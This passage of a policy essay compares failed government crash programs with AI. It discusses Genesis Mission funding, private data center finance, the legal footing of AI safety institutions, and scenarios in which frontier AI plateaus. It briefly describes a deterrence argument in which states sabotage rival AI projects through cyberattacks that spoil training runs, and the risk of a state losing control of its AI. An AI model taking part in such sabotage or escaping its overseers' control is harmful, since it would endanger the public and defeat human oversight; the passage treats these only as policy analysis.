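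The corporation also shows the limits of legal duties, which seem to last when a particular party can enforce them. The 1980 act set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and at least 2 million by 1992. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* blamed these targets on a panic about oil running out. The industry fell far short of them, with no consequences. Texas could demand its money back, and Idaho can hold the Energy Department to its 2035 deadline, but nobody could enforce the production targets.

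### Does fame bias the sample?

The main cases are famous partly because they left records, veterans and buildings for historians to study, so they probably make survival look more common than it is. Kaufman made a similar mistake when he started from agencies that had already lasted.

The two extra programs are only a weak check, because they are famous too. The 630-A and the beryllium oxide reactor are better evidence, because hardly anybody remembers them. They appear here only because they occupied the nuclear aircraft's old buildings in Idaho. There must be many more like them that nobody has written up.

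Fame can also bias the sample the other way, because journalists like to write about abandoned facilities. A fair sample would include every crash program from the day it started, as Lewis did for agencies, but nobody seems to have compiled one. Without it, the table can show that a program may keep 13 percent of its peak or 162 percent, but not which is typical.

### Where the safety rules came from

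The programs' own accidents mostly produced narrow safety changes, such as the French ban on heavy alcohols and Monju's new temperature probes. Japan's broad reform came after Fukushima. Monju's sodium fire hurt nobody, which may be why it changed so little outside the program.

Outside regulators produced the firmest limits. Health officers in Idaho could stop a nuclear jet engine if the wind was unfavorable, and Congress refused to pay for missile defense tests that broke the older reading of the 1972 treaty. Both could refuse without losing their jobs or budgets. The Atomic Energy Commission was a mixed case because its two jobs conflicted. Strategic Computing had no regulator and produced no limits.

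Facilities that engineers later reused for safety research produced measurements, but not every safety experiment led to a new limit. The Loss-of-Fluid Test and the 1986 shutdown tests both ended up supporting lighter requirements.

Exemptions from rules lasted about as well as the rules did. The treaty limits on missile defense held for thirty years, and the Missile Defense Agency's freedom from normal testing and purchasing rules was largely intact after twenty. Both lasted because ending them required someone to act, and the people who benefited had good reason to resist.

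The collider also had exemptions, but they ended differently. The Energy Department habitually left some costs out of its accelerator estimates, and for the collider it omitted about $1.2 billion, including $500 million for the detectors. The project also sat outside the department's normal reporting channels. After the cancellation, the department changed how it adds up project costs. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but an exemption probably lasts as long as the organization that uses it, and a public failure is probably one of the few things that can remove it.

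### What would have happened anyway

Some of the results that supporters tend to credit to a failed program would have appeared without it. MOSIS and government-funded speech recognition began before Strategic Computing, and the Loss-of-Fluid Test would probably have gone ahead in Idaho without the bomber program's buildings.

The Super Collider is a rare case where we can see what happened without the program. Its main scientific purpose was to find the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had predicted in the 1960s, and CERN's smaller collider found it in 2012. If the American machine had been finished and had found the particle first, its supporters would rightly have credited the program with the discovery. But the gain would have been finding the particle earlier, perhaps by a few years, along with whatever the machine's higher energy might have revealed.

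The programs should also be compared with what the government would otherwise have funded, rather than with no spending at all. Noll points out elsewhere that changes in national security priorities have shifted federal research spending for a decade or more. Without the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Pentagon of the 1980s would very likely have paid many of the same engineers to do other military research. Nobody can observe what they would have invented. People also don't always move to the next most useful project, and some of the collider's physicists went into finance.

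The costs of these programs are much easier to attribute than the benefits. Without the molten-salt program there would be no fuel salt in the tanks at Oak Ridge, and without the breeders there would be far less separated plutonium in Britain and Japan. Any accounting will therefore be somewhat unfair to these programs, because the cleanup costs are certain and the benefits are arguable. The strongest claims of benefit are for results that needed the program's own hardware. For example, the 1986 shutdown tests needed a working sodium-cooled reactor whose operators knew it well, and without the breeder program the United States would have had no reason to own one.

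## What has been built for AI under the language of a national mission

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This government-funded program was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. The report defines AGI by two standards at once, as AI that is as good as people in every kind of thinking and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended giving the goods those companies need a "DX" rating, the highest in military purchasing, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Congress has not set up the program.

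A year later, President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The commission had wanted the government to pay for building AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) gave Apollo as the inspiration. Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

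On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It is an AI policy task force and has no laboratories.

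### Objections to the comparison

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), contrasts the Manhattan Project's single goal with the 26 that Genesis started with. The Department of Energy's call for applications then listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26. In July 2026 the White House announced 18 more broadly drawn challenges, ranging from childhood cancer to tracing the source of nuclear material.

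The Department of Energy's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure either one. The order itself contains no such target.

A different objection applies to the commission's AGI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that openly races for AI far beyond human ability would invite sabotage. Rivals would act before the project finished, because the leading state might lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate them. Data centers are also fairly easy to damage, whether with a missile or with a cyberattack that spoils a training run. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

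The argument depends on rivals being able to see and reach each other's projects. They probably can while training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats sabotage as something to plan for. It expects espionage and cyberattacks to come before open threats, and recommends investing heavily in protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

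The historical evidence for the sabotage argument is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A cyberattack is much easier to order than a bombing raid, so this precedent doesn't show whether a state would sabotage an AI project. The argument also applies to companies, since the same paper describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, and a rival that feared a public project would have reason to fear those too. Genesis is a poor target, because a better model of a fusion reactor does not threaten anyone's survival.

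### The first year of Genesis

The White House science office leads the mission and has a total budget of $8.0 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Department of Energy does most of the work, led by Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The main product is supposed to be a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, government datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories, so that AI agents can propose hypotheses and test them.

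The order set six main deadlines, which fall on these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the department had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February | Identify the available computers |
| 24 March | Pick the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July | Review the laboratories' robotic equipment |
| 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
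| 24 November | Report to the president |

Only the August deadline was for a working system, and even then the order required the department only to "seek to" demonstrate the platform, subject to available appropriations. This schedule is slow for a crash program, given that the wartime research office could review a proposal within a week.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department could still cancel during negotiations.

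In October the Department of Energy added six small projects and twelve larger ones worth $159 million, including a simulation of a fusion device and a project to design chips for space. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297, although the earlier 278 and these 18 add up to 296. The department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

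### Which money is new

The order that launched Genesis committed no money. The department's first awards, $320 million in December 2025, went largely to national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The department then offered about $294 million for the projects.

IFP found that most of that $614 million came from the department's regular budget, including money for research that its Office of Science was already funding. The new money came from the 2025 tax law, which provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $265 million went into these two rounds, it would cover only 43 percent of their total. The original 26 challenges also came largely from existing projects at the laboratories.

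The "more than $5 billion" announced in July 2026 is harder to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, and these contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. It gives no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much the agencies would have spent anyway, and the total should not be read as a new appropriation.

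Many scientists suspect that other fields are paying for Genesis. The president's fiscal 2027 request would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.14 billion, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). Biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent. In March the department said it would merge its divisions for high-energy and nuclear physics, and some physicists expected the savings to go to AI. Adrian Cho, a science journalist, quoted an observer who warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science." In Tech Policy Press's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the Biden White House's science office, said Genesis can't substitute for the work of agencies like the National Science Foundation, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by 55 percent.

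Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds in an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The accounts support part of the complaint, since Genesis has clearly absorbed money that the Office of Science would otherwise have spent under other names. The claim that cuts elsewhere are paying for Genesis is weaker. The 13 percent cut is only a request, Congress did not enact a similar cut requested a year earlier, and the administration had separate political reasons for cutting climate research.

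The administration's biggest request for new AI spending is $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support three supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The money would come from hydrogen projects that Congress funded under Biden. At the time of IFP's analysis, the House had signaled that it would not agree and the Senate was still deciding.

### Who pays for the data centers

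Private spending on AI is much larger. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect roughly $650 billion in combined capital spending that year, mostly on data centers and chips. At that rate, they would spend as much as Genesis's first two rounds ($614 million) in a little over eight hours, and as much as the full $5 billion in less than three days. IFP suggests the department may do better coordinating than trying to lead in computing.

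The race to build the most capable AI is not a crash program, whatever officials call it, because crash programs are publicly funded. Companies and their investors own nearly all the facilities and owe the debt. The largest cloud companies were on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' November 2026 report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

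In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data center campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta rents the buildings on short, renewable leases and has guaranteed part of their value if it leaves. This arrangement keeps most of the debt off Meta's books but leaves the company with some of the risk.

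The public does bear some of the risk. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Idaho and Oak Ridge, for privately built data centers. It also lent $1 billion to help restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

### Britain and China

Britain's efforts are closer to an industrial policy than a crash program. Its 2025 plan promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. China uses more of the language of a national plan. Its 2017 strategy aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by the same year. A national AI fund of about ¥60 billion ($8 billion) supports companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes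 heavy subsidies for AI and other favored industries, but such broad subsidies are not a single project to build AGI.

### What the safety institutions rest on

Governments and companies have also built institutions to test and limit AI. The table lists the main ones by legal basis.

| Institution | Rests on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US | A Commerce Department decision, and agreements with companies | Test models that companies offer |
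| AI Security Institute, UK | A ministerial decision, and agreements with companies | Test models that companies offer |
| Early-access framework, US | An executive order | Ask to see top models up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord | Company promises | Nothing if a company breaks its promise |
| Company safety frameworks | Company promises, partly backed by state law | Delay or restrict the company's own models |
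| California's frontier AI law | State statute | Fine companies up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Similar duties, due to start in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European law | Fine model developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

The American and British testing bodies began as AI safety institutes in November 2023. The American one followed an order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute survived. That June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and told it to concentrate on national security risks and on helping American companies. The British body, which had about £66 million a year, replaced "safety" with "security" in its name the same year. Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model.

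The early-access framework is voluntary and comes from a June 2026 order that disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls, which, unlike the framework, rest on a statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. It's hard to check how the framework works because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

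Six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia were among the executives at the meeting. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed building more data centers.

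The companies' own safety frameworks are older. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take when a model is close to having them. Each company can change its framework at any time.

California's law, in force since January 2026, makes part of this a legal duty. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They may change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

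The European rules are the hardest for a company to change. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The rules cover American companies that sell in Europe. Many of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

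## What the cases suggest if frontier AI stopped advancing quickly

This section considers a hypothetical, because at the end of 2026 there is no sign of a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown in the progress of the most capable AI systems. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

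Critics of these numbers mostly dispute their size. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty about how long the human testers take. This changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data on real work inside the AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure still rose between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts.

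METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one developer from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with no bottleneck in sight. Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

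### Four ways it could stop

AI developers could hit a technical limit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes this in a scenario called "Progress stalls", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces. The possible causes it lists are diminishing returns from bigger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a drop in investment and a lack of new algorithms. The scenario assumes that little changes after 2025, so a stall beginning now would leave the world with stronger systems than the scenario describes.

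The closest case is Strategic Computing, whose expert systems stayed brittle even as computers got faster. Its managers moved the money to parallel computers, which were improving. AI companies would probably make a similar shift, toward cheaper and more convenient versions of their existing models. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht thinks the release was already a step in this direction, because OpenAI gave the name to a better product instead of waiting for a leap in ability.

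Of the possible causes of a slowdown, a funding collapse currently has the most warning signs. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The comparison somewhat understates the return, since some of that infrastructure will still earn revenue after 2030. But lenders have also become nervous. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). In the third week of November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Futures rebounded sharply the next Monday, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*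 (Croucher, 2026).

The Clinch River breeder reactor is the closest match for a slowdown caused by a stock market crash. Engineers could build a breeder, but the product wasn't worth the price, and Congress stopped paying for it. The match is imperfect because a crash doesn't immediately stop research. Leicht argues that most of the funding for the next few years of computing power was already committed, so models could keep improving for some time after investors pulled out.

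In a political halt, governments would stop the work while it was going well. Kalkar is a domestic example, where a state government refused to license a finished reactor, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is an international one. Congress enforced that treaty by refusing to pay for tests that broke it, but it can't do this to companies that spend their own money, so governments would have to monitor the chips instead. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that slowing AI down requires largely the same monitoring as halting it, and that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify each other's compliance, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

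Companies could also pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei called the delay, which is at least six weeks, very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, expect it to matter less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of the research continues.

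A company that paused frontier AI development alone would be in a similar position to the United States in 1977, when Carter deferred nuclear fuel reprocessing and France, Britain and Japan did not follow. If rivals were only a few months behind, the company would lose most of its reason to keep pausing. I expect a solo pause to last weeks or months, too short to count as a plateau.

### Budgets

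Private spending on new AI capacity would probably fall faster than spending on any of the government programs did. In the historical cases, a program kept its money when a legislature continued to vote for a named successor. Private AI spending has no such protection. A company can cut its building plans at its next board meeting, and the drop in borrowing over the summer of 2026 shows how quickly lenders can change their minds. This faster fall is among the safer predictions, at least if the cause were a funding collapse or a technical limit that investors believed in.

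Most of the money in the Genesis Mission's first two rounds came from ordinary research budgets, so many of the same laboratories would go on receiving much of the same funding if a later president dropped the name. Budget figures could then show that over half of the program's money had survived, even though what survived would be ordinary research funding rather than any part of a crash program.

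Military and security spending is harder to predict. Missile defense recovered because politicians found a new threat that suited an existing organization, and competition with China is an obvious candidate for that threat in AI's case. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long run if American AI stocks collapsed, and an agency defending its budget would use that argument. Other governments might spend more. In the "Plateau" scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, American investment stalls and Europe takes the chance to build on open-source models. The scenario is fictional, meant to help policymakers think, and has no probability assigned to it.

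Revenue would also limit how far private spending could fall, a protection no crash program had. On Gartner's pessimistic numbers, AI would still bring in several hundred billion dollars a year, and companies would keep paying to run the models that generate it.

### A $100 billion data center estate

As a numerical example of what could happen to facilities, suppose a company has just finished building $100 billion of AI data centers when progress stops.

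Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion, or 58 to 70 percent, goes to Nvidia. This estimate therefore assumes that $65 billion of the $100 billion went on chips, servers and the network connecting them, $20 billion on power and cooling equipment, and $15 billion on buildings and connections to the electric grid.

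Then the lifetimes. Since 2025 Meta has spread the cost of its servers over 5.5 years in its accounts, and it spreads the cost of buildings over as much as 30. The 15 years for power and cooling equipment is my rough guess. With an equal loss of value every year, the estate looks like this:

| Part | Cost | Life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $65 billion | 5.5 years | $5.9 billion | $0 |
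| Power and cooling equipment | $20 billion | 15 years | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Buildings and grid connections | $15 billion | 30 years | $12.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $31.7 billion | $16.7 billion |

About a third of the value remains after five years and a sixth after ten, nearly all of it in concrete, transformers and cables.

These are accounting values, and a real plateau would push them both up and down. Companies replace chips early mainly because better ones come out. If chip design also slowed down, old chips would stay useful for longer, and an eight-year life would leave the whole estate worth $50 billion after five years. But a funding collapse would force many owners to sell at once, to buyers who had just lost interest in AI. There has never been a market like that, so nobody can say what a used AI chip would be worth in it.

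The test buildings in Idaho stayed useful much longer than chips do, because thick walls and empty desert don't go out of date. The hangar was still in use more than forty years after it was built, long after it would have been fully depreciated.

If frontier AI stopped advancing quickly, the facilities most likely to survive would be the substations and power lines built for data centers, followed by the buildings. A site with permission to draw a gigawatt from the grid is valuable to almost any heavy industry and to whoever builds the next data center. The chips, which cost the most, would be the least likely to survive.

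This also undermines the reassuring comparison with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Croucher points out that many of the companies that laid those networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. Fiber can sit unused in the ground for decades and still work, whereas a chip left idle for six years would have reached the end of its useful life on Meta's books.

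In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, director of AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes buying the chips while they are still useful. Congress would authorize federally funded research centers, a category that includes most national laboratories, to buy failed data centers and run them as a public cloud service, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*.

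The precedents for that are fairly good, because most reuse of crash programs' leftovers has happened at national laboratories. The difficulty is scale, since buying the example estate at its five-year value would take about four years of the Energy Department's Office of Science budget. A bankruptcy sale could be far cheaper, but the estate would still draw nearly two gigawatts, which costs about a billion dollars a year at $60 per megawatt-hour.

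Delay is the other danger. A dispute over ownership held up the reuse of the Super Collider's equipment. The AI chips would lose almost $12 billion in value every year, so a two-year dispute would wipe out more than a third of their purchase price. Data centers owned partly by an investment fund and partly by a tenant, like Meta's in Louisiana, seem prone to such disputes.

The public could also be left with costs if data centers closed, because ordinary customers might end up paying for the power plants and lines that power companies are building for them. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* calls for regulators to design electricity rates that prevent this, and suggests that public agencies consider buying distressed energy assets. These costs are the closest AI equivalent to a cleanup liability, but they are only financial, unlike the salt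 at Oak Ridge, which a contractor has to watch for decades.

### People

In most of the cases, people kept using their skills after the funding ended, as long as they found related work. DARPA's speech researchers found it in commercial products, while many of the Super Collider's scientists had no other machine to work on. AI researchers look more like the speech group because they can write software, analyze data and run large computer systems, which are skills that employers in most industries want.

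The practical knowledge of how to run an enormous training job could be lost, since few people have it and companies keep it secret. In 1994, Oak Ridge still had its reports but also needed its retired engineers. A five-year plateau would be too short to lose this kind of knowledge completely, but a thirty-year one might be long enough. The AI models that now do part of the research would still be running, an advantage Oak Ridge did not have.

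Where staff go after a plateau depends heavily on its cause. They scatter if funding collapses, but in a voluntary pause they stay with the same employer and change jobs within it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work, a small-scale mission substitution that could easily be reversed.

Research for public purposes is more exposed to funding cuts. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* notes that companies pay for much of the research on using AI for drug discovery, disaster planning and energy, and might cut it in a crisis. It recommends that Congress keep that research going.

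### Which safety institutions would last

The bodies that test and limit AI depend on very different kinds of support, so a plateau would strain some more than others. The last column is an untested judgment based on the historical cases.

| Institution | Who could end it | Likely effect of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The commerce secretary or the president | Would need a new task, and has already accepted one |
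| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Much the same |
| US early-access framework | The president | Little to do if no stronger models arrive |
| White House accord and company frameworks | Each company | Staff cuts, then neglect |
| California's law | The state legislature, or a federal court | Duties continue, unless companies shrink below the law's thresholds |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member states | Duties continue |

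There is a decent argument that separately funded testing bodies and statutes would last longer than promises tied to the race.

1. An institution tends to last when ending it requires somebody to act. Lewis's figures on agencies that Congress created by law point the same way. A company can let its safety framework lapse without announcing anything, but California's legislators would have to vote.
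2. An institution is also safer when its money doesn't come from the thing it restrains. Health officers in Idaho could stop a nuclear jet engine because the Air Force didn't pay their salaries. A safety team inside an AI company shares a budget with the people it is supposed to slow down, and a company short of cash would have to choose.
3. Company promises also depend on competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose the company with the better safety practices and rivals then copy those practices. Amodei says this works better for a company in the lead. In a slump nobody is recruiting much, and the pressure to copy would weaken just when managers were looking for savings.

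The third point is the one that worries me most, because it uses the industry's own account of why voluntary safety works.

History doesn't completely support the argument. The missile defense organization began as a defense secretary's order and lasted because Congress liked funding it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was law, but a president ended it. Reliable funding may therefore matter as much as a statute. The American testing center has also outlived the order behind it. I have moderate confidence in the ranking in the table and none in exact dates.

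Laws can also become irrelevant without being repealed. California's heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. A developer could fall below the revenue threshold in a crash, or keep its new models below the computing threshold by making them smaller and more efficient. Legislators who wanted the rules to keep applying during a plateau would tie them to what a model can do or how many people use it.

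### Would a plateau make the rules unnecessary?

One objection is that many of these rules exist because AI is quickly becoming more dangerous, so they could be dropped if that stopped. Keeping them would then be the kind of bureaucratic survival that people complain about in the Missile Defense Agency. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) fairly states this view for cybersecurity. If progress stalls, the worst projected cyberattacks may never happen, and existing safeguards could be enough.

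The paper's answer is that present models already strain the usual defenses, particularly when they can use tools and act on their own. Models have improved since the paper appeared in February 2026, which strengthens that answer. If progress plateaued, people would still use the existing models, and some would use them to write malware or commit fraud. Attackers and defenders would both have years to learn what these models can do.

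Each side is right about some of the rules. Amodei wants a law with five elements, two of which deal with speed. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. The other gives the government some control over how fast frontier AI advances. Neither would have any effect if no stronger models were coming. The remaining three, risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, would still apply to models in daily use, though the testers would have less new work.

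American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept supervising the hundred or so that were running. Closing it because the industry had stopped growing would have made no sense. Most of the Loss-of-Fluid tests, and the 1988 revision of the cooling rules that drew on them, date from that period. Since 1990 the commission has had to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so its income has depended on running reactors rather than new orders. An AI testing body funded by fees on widely used models would have a similar source of income if frontier development slowed, as long as the companies paying the fees stayed solvent.

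### Would a crash help or hurt the case for rules?

People who have thought about a slowdown disagree most on its politics. Leicht thinks that a burst bubble would badly hurt AI policy while AI itself kept improving. Experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others, so a crash would look like proof that they were wrong. Safety policy would suffer most, because it asks politicians to believe the most dramatic forecasts. Leicht advises these experts to keep quiet for a while after a crash, since explaining what they really meant would only remind people of their forecasts. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, an essay from the effective altruism community, also raises the concern that the public would brand safety advocates as alarmists.

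*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a crash would be the best moment to impose restrictions because it would weaken the AI companies, distract their executives and turn journalists against them. It argues that safety advocates are badly placed to use that moment because they have spent years advising institutions from the inside. It says the United States was "demolishing" its AI Safety Institute, and treats this as evidence that the inside approach was failing. That turned out to be too strong, since the institute is still testing models under another name.

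The historical cases tend to support Leicht's view. Running out of money did not lead any of the programs to produce a broad safety reform. Japan's reform came after the Fukushima disaster.

The events of November 2026 are more mixed. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centers in 40 out of 41 local ballot measures, in the same weeks that AI stocks were falling. So public anger can produce restrictions during a downturn. But these measures limit construction and don't affect what a model will help people do. Leicht's prediction also hasn't really been tested, because METR's numbers clearly show that progress had not stopped.

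Others think a slowdown would be good for the industry. Croucher hopes the sell-off will bring discipline. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, so companies could stop an expensive race and concentrate on serving customers. They may well be right about most offices, but their argument applies less to laboratories and militaries, which have more reason than an insurance company to want stronger systems.

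Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether, and how much, to slow AI deliberately. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The main point of dispute is how long the safety work needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic slowdown can't be enough.

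### Where the comparison breaks down

These cases are all government programs, while frontier AI is mostly a private business. Congress cancelled Clinch River in a single vote, but a private slump would happen through bankruptcies, mergers and sales, and the main successor could be a bank or a competitor. Public auditors wouldn't report on it, so there might be much less of a record. The budget comparisons are therefore the weakest part of the analogy.

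AI also works, and more than a billion people use it. None of the historical programs had customers like that. That use should preserve more of AI than survived from any of these programs, but it doesn't guarantee the profits investors expect. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024, and they see companies moving from the most expensive models to cheaper ones with downloadable weights.

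Released model weights can't be cleaned up the way nuclear material can. The fuel salt at Oak Ridge sits in two tanks in a known location, but weights are a file, and once a company has published them or a thief has copied them, nobody can collect every copy. A government that wanted to deal with a dangerous model after a plateau would have to protect the possible targets, which is another reason to expect some of the safety work to continue.

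AI could start again much faster than a reactor program. Companies took about half a century to return to molten salt reactors, and they then had to learn how to make the coolant. After a pause, an AI developer would still have its model weights, its code and whatever chips still worked. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* expects any plateau to be temporary, because computing power and algorithms would keep improving until the business looked attractive again. It also warns that policymakers would grow complacent in the meantime.

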